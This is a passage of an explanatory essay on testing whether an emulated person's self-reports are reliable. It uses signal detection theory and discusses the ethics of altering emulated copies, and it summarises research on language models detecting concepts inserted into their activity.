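Suppose, again for illustration, that 60% of the altered copies and 5% of the unaltered ones report a change. Then 40% of altered copies and 95% of unaltered ones would say "I feel the same", a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. If the same rates held for real copying errors, hearing this from the emulation would raise the daughter's probability that it is faithful to her mother from 0.5 to about 0.70, compared with 0.54 in the first example. Hearing "I feel different" would lower it to about 0.08.

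The two percentages depend both on how well a copy can detect a change and on how ready she is to mention it. Psychologists separate these with signal detection theory. They suppose that things seem more or less odd to a person from one occasion to the next, in a bell-shaped distribution, and that a real change shifts the whole distribution upwards. The person reports a change whenever the oddness passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written *d*′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two distributions in standard deviations:

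*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the hit rate, the share of altered copies that report a change, and *F* is the false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered copies that do. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0. Since *z*(0.60) is 0.25 and *z*(0.05) is −1.64, *d*′ is about 1.9. The first example, with a hit rate of 20%, had a *d*′ of only 0.8. If copies reported a change whether or not the engineers had altered them, the two rates would be equal and *d*′ would be zero.

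The same sensitivity can go with very different answers. In this table *d*′ is 1.9 throughout, and only the threshold moves:

| Readiness to report a change | Unaltered copies reporting one | Altered copies reporting one | Probability faithful after "same" | Probability faithful after "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| As above | 5% | 60% | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| High | 25% | 89% | 0.87 | 0.22 |

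If the teacher hates to make a fuss, her "I feel the same" is weaker evidence than it would be from a complainer with equal insight. Her answer would be more informative if the family urged her to mention anything that seems off. Interviewers could also ask how sure she is. Ferrara found that one language model gave the same yes-or-no answer on every scorable trial, but was less confident in it when someone had altered the model's activity.

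The number of copies limits how precisely we can estimate the reliability of the reports. If 60 of 100 altered copies report a change, the true rate could easily be between 50% and 70%, and the daughter's probability that the emulation is faithful after it reports "same" could be between about 0.66 and 0.76. If 12 of 20 copies report a change, her probability could be between roughly 0.61 and 0.83. Each extra copy may be a person, which is a moral reason against making more of them to get a better estimate.

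### Changing a state to see whether the report follows

A report can be accurate without depending on the thing it describes. Someone who answers "Fine, thank you" every morning, however she feels, is right on the mornings when she is fine. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls the missing property grounding, which means that the description would have been different if the state had been different.

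To test this for anxiety, engineers would first need to find the activity that accompanies it in the teacher, perhaps with a decoder trained before the scan. They could then raise that activity by a different amount in each of five copies and ask each one to rate her anxiety. If the ratings rose with the activity, that would be good evidence that the reports depended on it. If the ratings stayed flat while the more anxious copies startled more easily and kept checking the door, the reports would have some other source, possibly an old belief that she is a calm person, as in the patients with frontotemporal dementia.

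Engineers could also separately alter the other things that contribute to her saying "I feel the same", such as her memory of past feelings or the speech decoder. If her answer changed when they altered only the decoder, the family would learn that some of the answer came from the decoder.

A report may depend on a state indirectly. For example, an impatient copy might hear herself snap at someone and conclude that she has become impatient. Lindsey does not count such cases as introspection, because the subject is reading her own behaviour as an outsider would. Her family might not care about the difference, since her conclusion would be correct. But the difference matters for her first answers, because she gives them before she has any impatient behaviour to observe. Interviewers should therefore question some copies immediately and others after a month.

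These tests trace a report back to the activity that causes it. They don't show that the activity is felt, since a functional copy without experience would give the same answers.

### Inserting concepts into a language model

The existing parallel is a series of experiments on language models, programs that learn to predict text and are then usually trained further to act as helpful assistants. The experiments are by Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and first released the results in October 2025. To get a pattern that stood for bread, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity in response to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could insert thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed an inserted thought.

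A trial counted as a success if the model said it noticed something before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never claimed to notice anything. If we treat all the failures as "nothing there", that answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, hardly better than the teacher's in the first example. The model noticed inserted random patterns in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a greater strength. When Lindsey left out the explanation and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed.

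Other researchers have repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, inserted the pattern while a model processed the start of a conversation and removed it before questioning the model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested the effect of removing a model's trained habit of refusing requests.

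| Model and condition | Reported an insertion when there was one | Reported one when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3 235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4% to 54%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4% to 32%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, bare question (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | 0.3% | 0.2% |
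| The same, after reading how such detection could work | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same, without the habit of refusal | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The rows use different definitions of success, so they can't be used to rank the models. Zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. The last row gives a *d*′ of about 1.8, close to the invented figure for the teacher.

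Researchers disagree about what the models notice. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen often detected that something had happened but made up what it was. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that left the model's internal activity unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Models that had passed Lindsey's test often called this an inserted thought too, so they may have been detecting general oddness. Ferrara took more than 78,000 measurements on eight smaller models, and none could tell real alterations from shams. A simple program reading the activity of two of these models could usually tell the difference, so the signal was present in those two. A specially trained model identified all 100 alterations and all 100 shams.

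Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked models the harder question of which of ten places in the text had received the pattern. Three models were right 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% by guessing, though the researchers had picked concepts that the models located well. The models also correctly answered "none" on 63% to 89% of trials where no pattern had been added. A few dozen components largely controlled whether a model reported a change, and resetting them could stop the report while other components still encoded the location. Anosognosia may work similarly when a patient denies her paralysis but moves in ways that take account of it.

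A language model differs from an emulated person because engineers train it on text instead of copying it from a brain, so it has no original to resemble. An inserted concept is also a brief disturbance, more like a stray thought than a lasting change such as a loss of patience. The way a model answers also comes largely from its training. Before its assistant training, Gemma claimed an insertion about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The teacher would answer with the habits of a lifetime, so none of these rates predicts hers.

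The methods are more useful to her family than the rates. Pearson-Vogel's results show how much a briefing can matter, and the text that helped Qwen made a Llama model less accurate, so the emulation test should compare several briefings. It should also use the idea behind Singh's extra trials by including unaltered copies who have just had a sleepless night or bad news. If these copies report being changed as often as the altered ones do, the reports are a sign of distress rather than faulty copying.

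### Planted errors and unknown ones

The engineers would measure how well the teacher notices planted errors, but her family wants to know about unplanned ones. The hit rate depends heavily on the size of the error, so an average over planted errors could mislead them. Suppose copies notice 10% of small alterations, 60% of medium ones and 95% of large ones, with false alarms still at 5%. If 60% of real copying errors are large and 30% are medium, "I feel the same" raises the daughter's probability to 0.80. If 80% are small and only 5% are large, the same report raises it to 0.55. The test measures the hit rate for each size, but not how common each size is among real copying errors.

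Engineers could narrow this gap by producing planted errors with the same process that produces real ones. They could run the tracing software, uncorrected, on a stretch of brain tissue that proofreaders had fully checked, and record its mistakes. Copies built with that pattern of mistakes would be much better stand-ins than copies with synapses deleted at random. This method would not help with faults that nobody has recognised, such as a chemical process that every model leaves out.

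A harder problem is that the emulation used to make the "unaltered" copies may itself be altered. The test measures how well she notices changes from the model as built, but the daughter cares about changes from her mother. All 200 copies would share any error from the scan, and if that error had shifted a feeling and the memory of it together, none would have a reason to mention it. They might still notice further alterations very well, so a high *d*′ would be only moderately reassuring about errors already in the model. A low *d*′ would be more decisive, because a copy that overlooks large planted errors can't be trusted to have noticed the original ones.

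Companies might prefer to test copies of a few volunteers and apply the average to everyone, but people differ so much in how well they know themselves that the daughter would learn little about her mother from that average. Testing copies of her mother instead would put those copies at risk.

### Harm, consent and deception

If emulated people can suffer, then turning up an emulation's anxiety means deliberately making a person anxious. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for animals, which BioEdge (2026) explains as treating a software brain with the same respect as the laboratory animal it copies. By the same reasoning, a committee could ask whether it would allow the experiment on a living volunteer. Volunteers do take drugs that lower their dopamine for a few hours, so the committee might allow a brief, mild version of that change in an emulation,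 but it would not allow cutting the fibres across a section of the cortex.

Engineers could undo any alteration by going back to the saved file, but that would erase whatever the altered copy had lived through in the meantime, and she might not see this as a cure. Keeping all the altered copies running would create a different problem. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's argument that if we may not pull the plug on a biological person in some condition, we may not do it to an emulation in that condition either. He foresees a large number of emulation "patients" who need significant resources and contribute nothing to improving the technology, and a test with 100 altered copies could create 100 of them in an afternoon.

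The original could agree to these experiments before the scan. Her copies would remember agreeing, but some might want to withdraw once they were the ones being tested, and an altered copy might no longer be able to think through that choice. The engineers also couldn't rely on a copy's assurance that the experiment doesn't hurt, because they are running it to find out whether her reports are reliable.

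The safest tests are also the least informative. Shifting a copy's sense of colour or her taste for coffee would probably harm her very little, but it would reveal little about whether she would notice losing her patience or her affection. A reasonable compromise might be to start with small, brief, harmless alterations and go no further if copies notice none of them. Someone other than the company should decide where to stop. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that protecting emulated minds depends more on designing institutions than on individual ethics, and that several competing bodies would be better than one central authority.

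Stricter blinding would hide from each copy that she is an emulation. Researchers might want this because people's beliefs about emulation colour their answers. They could put the copy in a simulated hospital room and tell her that the doctors had postponed the scan. This would be a serious deception, because she could not refuse to take part in an experiment she didn't know about, and she might make plans to go home. Studies that deceive living volunteers normally tell them the truth afterwards, but a copy switched off at the end of the session would never hear it. She might also guess that she was an emulation, for instance because she was never hungry.

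The test does not need this deception. The emulation that the daughter eventually meets will know that she is an emulation, so the error rates that matter are those of copies who know it too. Engineers can tell every copy that she is an emulation and that they altered about half of the copies, and withhold only whether she is one of them. She can understand and accept that secrecy, as patients do in a drug trial with a placebo.

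Practising on animals first would avoid some of these problems and raise others. Sandberg expects animal emulations to precede human ones, according to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. But an emulated mouse can't say whether it feels the same, and the principle of analogy protects emulated animals too. Gizmodo also reports Sandberg's view that accurate virtual animals will probably require experiments on real ones.

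Some animals can show without words that they are unsure. In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton let rhesus monkeys either take a memory test or skip it for a smaller, certain reward. They did better on the tests they chose to take than on those they had to take, as if they knew when they had forgotten. Singh and colleagues recall that sceptics explained such findings without assuming that the animals monitor their own minds. Engineers could still check whether an altered monkey emulation skips more tests than an unaltered one. That would measure how much it doubts its memory of a picture it saw a minute ago, which is very different from judging whether its character has changed. The first emulations able to take the full test would therefore be human.
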